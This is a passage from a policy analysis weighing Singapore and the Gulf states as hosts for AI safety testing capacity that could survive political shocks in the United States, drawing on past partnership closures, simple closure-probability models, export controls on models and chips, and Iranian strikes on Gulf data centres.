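Foreign companies have faced this problem for much longer than safety researchers. Nathan Jensen, a political scientist, estimated in *Democratic Governance and Multinational Corporations* (2003) that democracies attract up to 70 per cent more foreign direct investment than authoritarian states, relative to the size of their economies. In *Political Risk, Democratic Institutions, and Foreign Direct Investment* (2008), Jensen drew on insurers who cover companies against expropriation and similar losses, and found that democracies carried lower risks, mainly because of the constraints on their executives. Pellegrino (2025), in *Safer trade among democracies?*, found that trade with democracies was less volatile from 1962 to 2018, and also suggested limits on executive power as the likely reason.

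Quan Li and Adam Resnick found a more mixed result in *Reversal of Fortunes* (2003), a study of 53 developing countries. Democracy helped to attract investment by protecting property rights, but it reduced investment once they held those rights constant. A host's courts are therefore a better guide than its elections, which favours Singapore over the other candidates. However, investors mostly fear losing mines, factories and profits, while a research institute has little to seize apart from its computers. Its main risk is that the host will end the partnership.

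Foreign-backed institutions have ended or moved in several of the relevant states, and in two of these five cases the decision came from home.

| Case | Who ended it | Notice | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale-NUS College, Singapore | Host university | Four years, from August 2021 | Students finished their degrees; a new college took over parts of the model |
| Private tutoring, China | Host government | Months at most, from July 2021 | Some companies, in other businesses |
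| International Science and Technology Center, Moscow | Host government | About five years, from 2010 | The organisation, in Astana, without Russia |
| US disease-control office, Beijing | Home government | Gradual cuts from 2017 | About 14 of 47 posts |
| Texas A&M campus, Qatar | Home university | Four years, from February 2024 | Enrolled students can finish by 2028 |

Yale-NUS was a liberal arts college that Yale University and the National University of Singapore (NUS) opened together in 2013. NUS told Yale of its decision to end the partnership only weeks before the announcement, and Yale's president said Yale would have preferred to continue. Singapore's education minister cited the college's cost and disappointing fundraising and denied that politics had played a part. The founding agreement let either side leave in 2025, and NUS used that right. So one of the world's steadiest governments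 oversaw the end of a flagship partnership after 12 years, but it kept to the contract and let every student graduate.

On 24 July 2021 the Chinese government published rules that barred private tutoring companies from making a profit on school subjects, raising money on stock markets or taking foreign capital. Officials had criticised the industry for months, but few investors expected rules this severe. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, dismissed 60,000 people and started selling farm produce by video. The case shows how quickly a government can dismantle a large industry when nobody can block the decision. It is a poor guide to how China would treat a small research partnership, because tutoring was a commercial industry that the government blamed for pressure on families.

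The International Science and Technology Center is the closest parallel to AI safety work. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set it up after the Cold War to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian research, so that they would not sell their skills. Russia announced its withdrawal by presidential decree in 2010 and left in 2015. The centre moved to Kazakhstan, another non-democratic state, and kept working with scientists from the other member countries. It survived because Russia gave long notice and the treaty had several members, but it lost the Russian scientists who were the main reason for creating it.

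The cuts to the American public health office in Beijing came from the United States, not China. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had reduced its staff in China from about 47 to about 14 since January 2017, leaving few people there when the coronavirus appeared. Nobody can know whether a full office would have learned of the outbreak sooner. The regents of Texas A&M University voted 7 to 1 to leave Qatar after 21 years, citing instability in the Middle East, and the Qatar Foundation, which paid for the campus, objected. Both sites were abroad, but people in the United States controlled them and could close them. A second institute that depends on the home government for its staff, licence or money offers very little protection against that government.

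These cases cannot provide a closure rate, because they are all partnerships that ended. Duke University's medical school in Singapore, also a partnership with NUS, admitted its first class in 2007 and is still running. But three of the five partnerships that ended had four or five years to wind down, and each rested on a formal agreement. The sponsors of a safety institute could ask for the same terms, since four years' notice given during a four-year presidential term would run past the end of that term. They could also ask for the right to take copies of the institute's methods and data when they leave.

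### Whether a bad decision gets reversed

Elections can reverse a programme's closure as well as cause it. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 after a change of president, and left again in January 2026. Someone running a programme through those years would have found the government maddening, but could realistically have hoped to regain its support.

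Non-democratic governments also correct their mistakes, but often only after a leader dies. According to Jones and Olken, China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Governments reverse policies faster when they feel threatened, as when China dropped its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, within weeks of street protests. Closing an AI institute would not threaten anyone's hold on power, so a government could easily leave that decision in place.

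A government that rarely changes its policies can still keep a site open less of the time than a democracy does, because it is also slower to reopen a closed one. Suppose an open site has a chance c of closing in any four-year term, and a closed site has a chance r of reopening. In the long run, the site is open r/(c + r) of the time. If the democracy has c = 0.3 and r = 0.5, its site is open 62.5 per cent of the time. If an unusually steady host has c = 0.1 and r = 0.05, its site is open only a third of the time, even though an open site there is a third as likely to close in any given term.

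After one term, the host's site is open with a probability of 0.90, against 0.70 for the democracy's, and the host stays ahead for about 20 years. A sponsor who wants protection for the next presidential term or two can therefore mostly ignore the host's lack of correction, provided the host closes sites as rarely as assumed. If it closes them as often as the democracy does, it falls behind by the end of the second term, with a probability of about 0.5 against 0.64.

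The model favours democracies in one respect, because it assumes that a reopened institute works as well as the original. In practice the staff will have found other jobs, and developers will have got used to refusing requests for access. Tsebelis's veto players also make reopening harder, since the same three American institutions that make a statutory institute hard to abolish would all have to agree to a new statute restoring it. Voters who remove a government over prices or immigration are not voting for an AI institute, so its return depends on whether the incoming ministers want one.

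## Singapore as a host

Singapore is the easiest of the four candidates to defend on grounds of stability, because it has had steady one-party rule and the Yale-NUS partnership ended in an orderly way, though the early case for putting AI safety work there had almost nothing to do with stability.

Before Singapore had a safety institute, a contributor to an effective altruist discussion guessed that a thriving hub there would cut the risk from AI by 16 per cent. The guess covered three possible futures. The first involved transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

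| Future | Probability | Cut in AI risk from a hub in Asia | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI appears first or mainly in Asia | 20% | 30% | 6 points |
| It appears elsewhere, but Asian awareness of the risk proves necessary | 40% | 20% | 8 points |
| Neither | 40% | 5% | 2 points |
| Total | 100% | | 16 points |

The contributor was "extremely unconfident" in these numbers and thought another site, such as Hong Kong, might be better. Fourteen of the 16 points come from futures in which Asian decisions matter a great deal. The hub was supposed to help by recruiting people who would otherwise leave for London or San Francisco, and by persuading Singapore's government, which other governments respect and copy, to take the risk seriously sooner.

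The closest thing to hedging in the argument was a remark that American and British immigration rules already kept some researchers out and might get tighter. The estimated total would be the same if Western politics were perfectly stable, so it does not support placing capacity in Singapore as a hedge. The estimate was also based on comparing a hub with no hub. Singapore now has part of one, and adding to it is presumably worth less than starting it.

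### What Singapore has now

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is a partnership between two existing bodies. The Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, leads the technical work. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, sets policy and deals with other governments. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* lists no staff count or separate budget. It mentions only a grant of S$50 million (about US$39 million) to the Digital Trust Centre, starting in October 2022. That grant also covers work on data sharing and the training of 100 researchers. Even if all of it went to AI safety, it would be about half of what the British institute gets in a year.

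Most of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's tests concern languages other than English, or agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The institute has worked with Japan to translate safety benchmarks, and with Canada to check whether AI models that grade other models do so consistently across languages. It also worked with South Korea to test whether agents would leak sensitive data during 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work. The institute reported that agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data, so a test that checks only the final result will miss some failures.

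These tests fill a gap, but they cover everyday products rather than the weapons and cyber-attacks in the British institute's remit. If a Western institute closed, its partner in Singapore could continue the work on agents and languages fairly easily, but would need new specialists for the most severe risks.

Singapore's best-known contribution is a list of research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Others came from the British, Japanese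 and Korean institutes and the European Union's AI Office, but none came from a US government body.

Few documents on AI safety have contributors from both Huawei and OpenAI, but these contributors took part as individuals, and research priorities are among the easier things to agree on. Casper and Mindermann write that sharing such research serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". The new edition recommends better tests of models that can detect when they are being tested, safeguards for models with published weights, and ways for society to withstand misuse. It doesn't commit any company or government to a limit. Much of the expertise also came from abroad, including the three lead writers, who were based at Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. IMDA supplied most of the secretariat.

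The largest sum, over S$1 billion, is for AI research in general. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's announcement, *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), the plan runs from 2025 to 2030 and covers fundamental research, applied research and talent. "Responsible AI" is one of four priorities under fundamental research, and the ministry gave no figure for safety. If the money were split evenly among the three areas, and the share for fundamental research evenly among its four priorities, responsible AI would get about US$13 million a year. That would be slightly more than the American centre's budget, but the label usually covers fairness and explainability as well as safety.

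FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, comes closest to what supporters of placement have in mind. It opened its first foreign office in Singapore, as FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026) reported in August. The office has research ties with the National University of Singapore and has worked with the Cyber Security Agency on the security of agents. A change of government in Washington would not close it directly, because FAR.AI is not a government body. But the office belongs to an organisation based in the United States and would probably close if that organisation ran out of money.

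### Whether Singapore moved differently

Singapore kept expanding its safety work while the American and British governments were refocusing theirs. In November 2024 it signed a safety agreement with Britain, which MDDI's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* linked to the aims of the international network of safety institutes. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* describes the next steps, including joint tests in ten languages and a pilot that paired testing firms with companies using AI. Singapore announced these initiatives at the 2025 Paris AI summit, the same week Peter Kyle renamed the British institute.

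| Date | Singapore | United States and United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Announces new safety initiatives in Paris | UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| April to June 2025 | Hosts the first research meeting and publishes the Consensus | US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| April to May 2026 | Hosts the second research meeting | US centre loses a director within days |
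| June 2026 | Signs a memorandum with Microsoft | US bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models |
| October 2026 | Launches testing schemes, signs a memorandum with Anthropic and proposes incident reporting | UK announces an extra £120 million for its institute |
| November 2026 | Seeks "trusted access" to AI chips | US requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore |

Singapore moved differently from Washington, but the contrast with London is weaker because the British institute has also gained money and staff since it was renamed. Singapore held a general election in May 2025, between the British and American renamings, but the ruling party won comfortably and the Singaporean institute kept its name and its partners. The international network through which Singapore does much of its joint testing has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the Network for Advanced AI Measurement,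 Evaluation and Science.

Two years of growth are weak evidence of how Singapore would treat safety work that got in the way of business, because so far the two have supported each other. In October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents, developed in consultation with more than 20 companies. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes the kit as one of several tools meant to build the country's reputation as a place to test AI. On the same day, IMDA named the first five firms accredited to test other companies' AI systems. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) quotes IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, as saying that the objective is to help organisations "adopt AI with greater confidence".

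This commercial motive will probably last, because a trading city benefits from reliable products and a reputation for checking them. But it gives less protection to research that might lead to advice against using a profitable model.

### Whose models Singapore can test

Singapore has no frontier AI developer, so its access to the most capable models depends on foreign companies. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. In May, MDDI told Parliament that the government was not one of them and could not test the model itself (*Response to PQ on AI-enabled Cybersecurity Risks*, 2026). Officials relied instead on published evaluations, threat intelligence and conversations with the major AI companies.

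IMDA then signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June. TechNode Global reported that the two would do joint research on agents, exchange findings and write a white paper on how governments could get "trusted access" to frontier models. The American and British institutes had already gone further, with agreements to evaluate Microsoft's frontier models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft is also not a leading frontier developer, though IMDA pointed out that the company has its own model and sells access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Lee Li Ying reported in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026).

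Anthropic signed its memorandum with the ministry on 14 October, when it opened an office in the city, and pledged technical exchanges to evaluate its models for safety and security. The company's head of Asia-Pacific policy said that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Australia had reached a similar agreement about six months earlier. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), the agreement includes joint evaluations and mirrors Anthropic's arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. Canberra or Tokyo would therefore be at least as good a site as Singapore for work that depends on access to American models.

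The state also has a financial interest in Anthropic, whose models it will help to evaluate. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, first invested in the company in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. In May, MDDI announced that OpenAI had committed more than S$300 million to the country's AI industry. These ties may make both companies more willing to cooperate. They also give the government a reason to prefer favourable evaluations of the companies' models, although there is no sign that it has influenced a test.

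### Whether the agreements would survive a change in US policy

An agreement like the memorandum between IMDA and Microsoft can guarantee little. On the day they signed it, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic could comply only by shutting off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

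The order lasted 18 days, until 30 June, by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). When it ended, Anthropic said Mythos 5 was cleared for release to American organisations. If Singapore had been testing either model under a memorandum, the work would have stopped at once, as would a British test. The order did not distinguish between allies and other countries, so neither country's relationship with Washington would have protected its work.

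Companies can also withdraw access without an order. In September, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5.1 model to American testers before release but not to the British institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. OpenAI still gave the institute early access to GPT-6 Astra around that time. But Britain's institute is larger than Singapore's and has been testing these models for longer, and even it could not count on access.

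Whether a memorandum survives therefore depends on what changes in Washington. If the US government underfunds its own centre or leaves it without leadership, American companies can still work with testers abroad. They might want to do more of it, since foreign customers will still ask for assurance. If the government restricts exports, a company's promises will not help. Both happened in 2026. Singapore offers some protection if Washington neglects its own centre, but almost none if it restricts exports, at least for tests that need the newest American models.

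The Singapore government seems to accept this. In its *Response to PQ on Continued Frontier AI Access for Singapore*, MDDI (2026) said in July that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access, and that Singapore would use several providers for resilience. Using several providers helps if one company fails or changes its terms, but it doesn't protect against an American export order if all the providers are American.

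Models with published weights offer a better fallback, because nobody can switch off a copy that Singapore already has. Casper and Mindermann cite estimates that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Researchers relying on them could not test a new closed model before its release, but they could still do plenty of useful research on safeguards and test methods. In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026), published during the June cut-off, Roy Ka-Wei Lee, a computer scientist in Singapore, proposes that important services be able to switch between models, with open and regional ones in reserve. SEA-LION, Singapore's open family of models for South-east Asian languages, could be one of these. A safety team could design its test software to switch between models in the same way.

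### Chips, and pressure from two sides

A new American rule requires companies in Singapore and four other countries to apply for export licences for advanced AI chips, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). Singapore's government was studying the rule and wanted to protect access for legitimate businesses, as Ng (2026) reported in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

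Chip export controls would be less dangerous for a safety team than losing access to models. A refused export licence blocks the next purchase but leaves existing machines running, so a team that owned its hardware could work for several years before falling badly behind. A team that rented computing power from an American cloud company would not have this protection. The sponsors of a site in Singapore could therefore reduce the risk by buying the computers at the start.

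Singapore attracts American scrutiny partly because Chinese companies also use it as a base. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they supply AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) calls this a gap in US export controls. The country's openness lets it bring American and Chinese researchers together, but also gives Washington a reason to restrict what Singapore can buy.

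Pressure from Beijing has been less visible in AI, but Singapore has felt it elsewhere. In November 2016 Hong Kong customs seized nine Singaporean army vehicles returning from exercises in Taiwan and held them for about two months. Many observers took this as a warning about Singapore's military ties with Taiwan. An institute that published damaging results about a Chinese model, or excluded Chinese laboratories from a meeting at Washington's request, might cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. China does not control Singapore's access to American models, but it could discourage Chinese researchers from attending the next Consensus meeting, and the document would lose most of its distinctive value without them.

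### Whether a small state can do more than convene

Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that Singapore's position between the United States and China gives it influence. Nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model reaches its outputs, so governments and customers have to trust procedures such as audits and certificates, and power shifts towards whoever runs credible ones. Singapore can work with the United States on one task and China on another without joining either side. Much of the region's data passes through its cables and data centres, so its certificates may also have influence in neighbouring countries.

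The argument is plausible for products sold in South-east Asia but harder to extend to the companies that build frontier models. Tran's evidence is mainly Singapore's infrastructure, its rankings and the adoption of its governance framework. Tran cites no case in which a developer changed or delayed a model because of a Singaporean audit, and says the paper does not offer a full causal theory. Singapore's cables and data centres serve American cloud companies, among others, which makes the country hard to bypass but also ties it to those companies.

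The accreditation scheme is a small practical test of Tran's idea. AsiaOne reports that accreditation lasts a year and recognises a firm only for specific kinds of testing. The scheme helps a bank find a competent tester for its chatbot, but it gives Singapore no power over the company that trained the underlying model. Singapore's market doesn't give it much leverage either. Koh reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Singapore uses Claude, the company's AI model, nearly six times as much as expected for its population. That is about as much use as an average country of 36 million people, so Anthropic would notice the loss of these customers but could easily absorb it.

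Singapore's Cybersecurity Act allows the Cyber Security Agency to direct the owners of critical infrastructure to act against a threat. A safety team in Singapore could therefore see its findings put into practice quickly, for example in banks or power companies, even if it had no say in how developers build their models.

At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot that would depend less on developers' goodwill. Countries would report serious AI incidents and near misses, much as airlines do. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), participants would first agree on categories of incident and on what to share, then test a secure way of exchanging it. Wong noted that most of what governments know about the safety of frontier models comes from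 the companies that make them. Users see failures too, and Singapore could collect their reports without American permission. The pilot is still a proposal, and users will miss problems that appear only inside a developer's laboratory.

If the pilot goes ahead, it would give Singapore ongoing work beyond hosting meetings. After a closure in Washington, Singapore could continue to analyse incidents, run tests in Asian languages, research open models and train new testers, but it could not continue pre-release testing of American models.

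A host as steady as Singapore can be worth having even if much of its capacity is unusable. In the earlier example, two democracies had a 0.195 chance of losing both sites. If Singapore has a 0.2 chance of closing its site, independent of closures at home, the chance of having no usable site is 0.3 × (1 − 0.8u), where u is the Singapore site's usability. This is below 0.195 when u is above about 0.44, compared with a threshold of 0.58 for the less steady host in the example. The 0.2 is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a cheap programme that suits the ruling party's economic plans.

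The usability figure has to reflect conditions after the home site has closed, when American models may be unavailable and Singapore's speech and foreign-influence laws still apply. A team that relied on open models, its own computers and incident reports could plausibly keep working under those conditions. But if a team's main purpose was to examine American models before release, an export order blocking access to them would end that work.

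## The Gulf states as hosts

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building AI data centres on a scale that Singapore cannot match, but they do very little research on severe risks from AI. Together with Qatar, they plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026). The largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) called it the largest such development outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus with American partners. OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco and Oracle are involved in the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE.

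Data centres count as safety capacity only if somebody uses them for safety work. A safety team would need only a tiny share of this hardware, so the Gulf's extra gigawatts give it less of an advantage over a smaller host than they appear to. The team would also need experienced colleagues and models to test, which are much scarcer there.

### Safety work in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The region's most detailed safety policy is the Frontier AI Safety Framework, which the company G42 wrote with SaferAI and METR, two non-profit groups that study how developers manage risk. If tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or automate a cyber-attack, G42 is supposed to apply stronger safeguards. The framework has four levels each for protection against misuse and security against theft of the model. It lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential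 future additions" to the dangers G42 tests for.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists G42 as one of only twelve developers that have published such a policy. But the policy covers G42's own models, whereas a safety institute tests other developers' models. According to Finance Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 unveils AI safety framework*, the company also promised regular internal audits and yearly external reviews, under a board led by its own executives. They could presumably weaken the policy if it became inconvenient.

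Some academics at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, work on safeguards. Some of them helped create Do-Not-Answer, a 2023 collection of 939 questions that a well-behaved model should refuse, and later a similar test in Arabic. This work is close to Singapore's on other languages, and a Western institute could share such a project with MBZUAI fairly easily. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in the same city, makes the Falcon models and publishes their weights. Like G42, it pledged at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a frontier safety policy, but it is not among METR's twelve.

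Saudi Arabia has less AI safety capacity. Its data and AI authority has published principles for ethical AI, and Riyadh hosts a UNESCO-backed centre for AI research and ethics. Neither body is known for testing models for dangerous abilities. Humain, the state-owned company behind the country's data centres, aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030.

In July 2025 the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, a policy school in Dubai, proposed a safety institute for the UAE in *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative*. The school conceded that the country had not turned its progress in AI into leadership on AI security. It claimed three advantages for the proposed institute: the UAE's strength in cybersecurity, its position as a trusted partner of competing AI powers, and the scale of state investment through G42 and the state-backed investment firm MGX. Neither the UAE nor Saudi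 Arabia appears to have founded such an institute since.

The cybersecurity claim is the most convincing, because people who already defend networks know what a dangerous model might be able to attack. The investment is real, but most of it pays for data centres. The claim to be trusted by competing powers has become less credible. In the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said, "The UAE is all in on American tech. We are not hedging." That may be sensible for a country that wants American chips, but it weakens the case for using the UAE as protection against American politics.

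### Computing power by American permission

A site in the Gulf would depend on several of the same things as one in the United States. It would use American chips, probably in data centres that American cloud companies run or help to run, and it would need American companies' permission to test their newest models.

TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes a series of concessions G42 made to keep its chip supply. G42 removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. The investment came with a binding agreement, backed by the US and UAE governments, that gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology. By February 2026 G42 was also building a monitoring system for American officials. According to the UAE Embassy, the system uses cryptography to track every workload and shows in real time whether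 anyone unauthorised is using the chips. American officials could therefore see a safety team that rented time on G42's machines, and the team would have no Chinese hardware to fall back on.

On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries for export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited as reasons the two countries' defence partnership and Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The UAE is the only country in the group that does not belong to the multilateral export-control regimes, and Saudi Arabia is not in the group, as Freifeld reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

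The change was narrower than much of the press coverage suggested. Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs point out that it widens the exceptions for recipients approved by name and leaves the licensing requirements in place. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives these terms for advanced AI chips:

| Recipient in the UAE | Access since July 2026 |
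|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, but the department intends to review applications favourably |
| Others, including state-owned companies and recipients of government grants | Licence or individual approval needed |

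A safety institute's access to chips would therefore depend on its legal form. A UAE government agency could buy them freely, while a non-profit that depended on government grants would need approval from the Commerce Department, which is supposed to decide within 30 days. So an institute could get chips most easily as a government agency, the form that would give it the least independence from its host.

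The department made the rule without public notice or comment, and it took effect the day it was announced. A later administration could narrow it just as quickly. Even if the rule stands, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. A sale would secure the chips but put the UAE's main AI company and its safety framework under American owners.

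The deadline falls about three months after Democrats take control of Congress, and some of them dislike the arrangement. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Elizabeth Warren, a senior Democratic senator, said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, and called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. An official who defended the policy at a congressional hearing in February denied any link between the stake and the chip approvals. Even if there is no link, the dispute gives a future administration a reason to reopen the terms.

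### When one shock reaches both sites

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a political shock in the United States closes the home institute over a four-year term. The same shock has a 0.5 chance of also closing the Gulf site, for example by cutting off its chips and models. The Gulf site has a separate 0.2 chance of closing for local reasons. If the American shock happens, the Gulf site has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of staying open and a 0.6 chance of closing, so the chance of losing both sites is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

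The Gulf site's total chance of closing is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. Ignoring the shared cause and treating the closures as independent would put the chance that both sites close at 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.096, about half the true figure of 0.18. The correlation between the closures is about 0.39.

A joint risk of 0.18 is barely lower than the 0.195 for the two democracies in the earlier example. The Gulf site loses this advantage if an American shock reaches it more than about 56 per cent of the time, or if its usability after a closure at home is below about 0.88. A steady and independent Singapore would need a usability of only 0.44.

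The assumption that half of all American shocks would reach the Gulf may be too pessimistic. In 2026 the American safety centre struggled while the UAE gained easier access to chips, and the same administration was responsible for both. Democrats are more likely to strengthen the centre, but they include the loudest critics of the chip deal. American safety work and Gulf computing power could therefore move in opposite directions, as a strict hedge requires. But this is only one year's evidence, and no safety team in the Gulf has benefited yet. The June order that cut off two Anthropic models would also have stopped any tests of them in Abu Dhabi.

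A sponsor who added a site in Singapore or the United Kingdom to one in the Gulf would still depend on Washington's trust in its hosts. In November 2026 the UAE, Qatar, Singapore and the United Kingdom were among ten signatories of a US-led declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology, as Combs reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). All four have an interest in keeping Washington's trust.

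### The Iranian strikes on data centres

A military attack could also close a site in the Gulf. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded with missiles and drones against several Gulf states. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the UAE run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*).

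404 Media counted about 60 AWS services out of action. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the failures disrupted banking, payments, ride-sharing, food delivery and business software. AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged" and advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

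Amazon provides local backup by dividing each cloud region into at least three zones. These are all within 100 kilometres of each other, but far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. The strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, so the usual recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A sponsor who put one safety team in Abu Dhabi and another in Riyadh would have the same problem, because one war could close both.

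The later attacks are harder to confirm. Drone activity reportedly disrupted the Bahrain region again around 23 March, but Amazon's public status page did not list a new event, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). At the start of April, Bahrain's interior ministry said an Iranian attack had set fire to a company's facility. The Financial Times identified the company as Amazon, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (2026).

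Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said they had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). Dubai's media office called this false (China Daily, 2026). A ceasefire began on 8 April, but in July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's data centre in Bahrain. Amazon did not confirm this on its status page (w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026). Morales, writing for Tom's Hardware, saw no effect on Amazon's services, since the company had long ago moved its customers elsewhere.

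### Whether the Gulf can still claim to be safe

Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that customers of cloud companies in the region should start moving their work elsewhere immediately. RUSI says the Gulf's carefully built image as a neutral and peaceful place to invest has been damaged, but adds that cheap energy and state money still attract builders.

Soliman argues that the war changed little. Gulf governments can invest for decades, their energy is cheap, and their data centres are close to users in South Asia and East Africa. By 6 May, Gulf defences had stopped about 93 per cent of Iran's ballistic missiles and 95 per cent of its drones. Brookfield, an investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead. The large American cloud companies mostly kept quiet about their plans, and some were waiting to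 see how the war ended.

Events since May have mostly supported Soliman. The Gulf's largest host gained easier access to chips in July, and in November Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI on government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). But Soliman had argued for American data centres in Dubai and Riyadh before the war, and so was hardly a neutral judge. The interception figures also look less reassuring as totals, since 403 missiles and drones got through.

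Soliman is probably right about investors, but a safety institute has different needs. It uses too little electricity for cheap energy to matter much, and it gains nothing from being close to users in Mumbai. Its main asset is its staff, who may have families and can refuse to move to a city within range of Iranian missiles. A government can pay to rebuild a data centre, but an institute that lost half its researchers after an attack might never recover.

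An institute's American connections could also make it a target. After the March strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included offices of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In July the United States and the UAE set up a joint military task force on AI in Abu Dhabi. An institute there that tested models for American companies would find it hard to look neutral.

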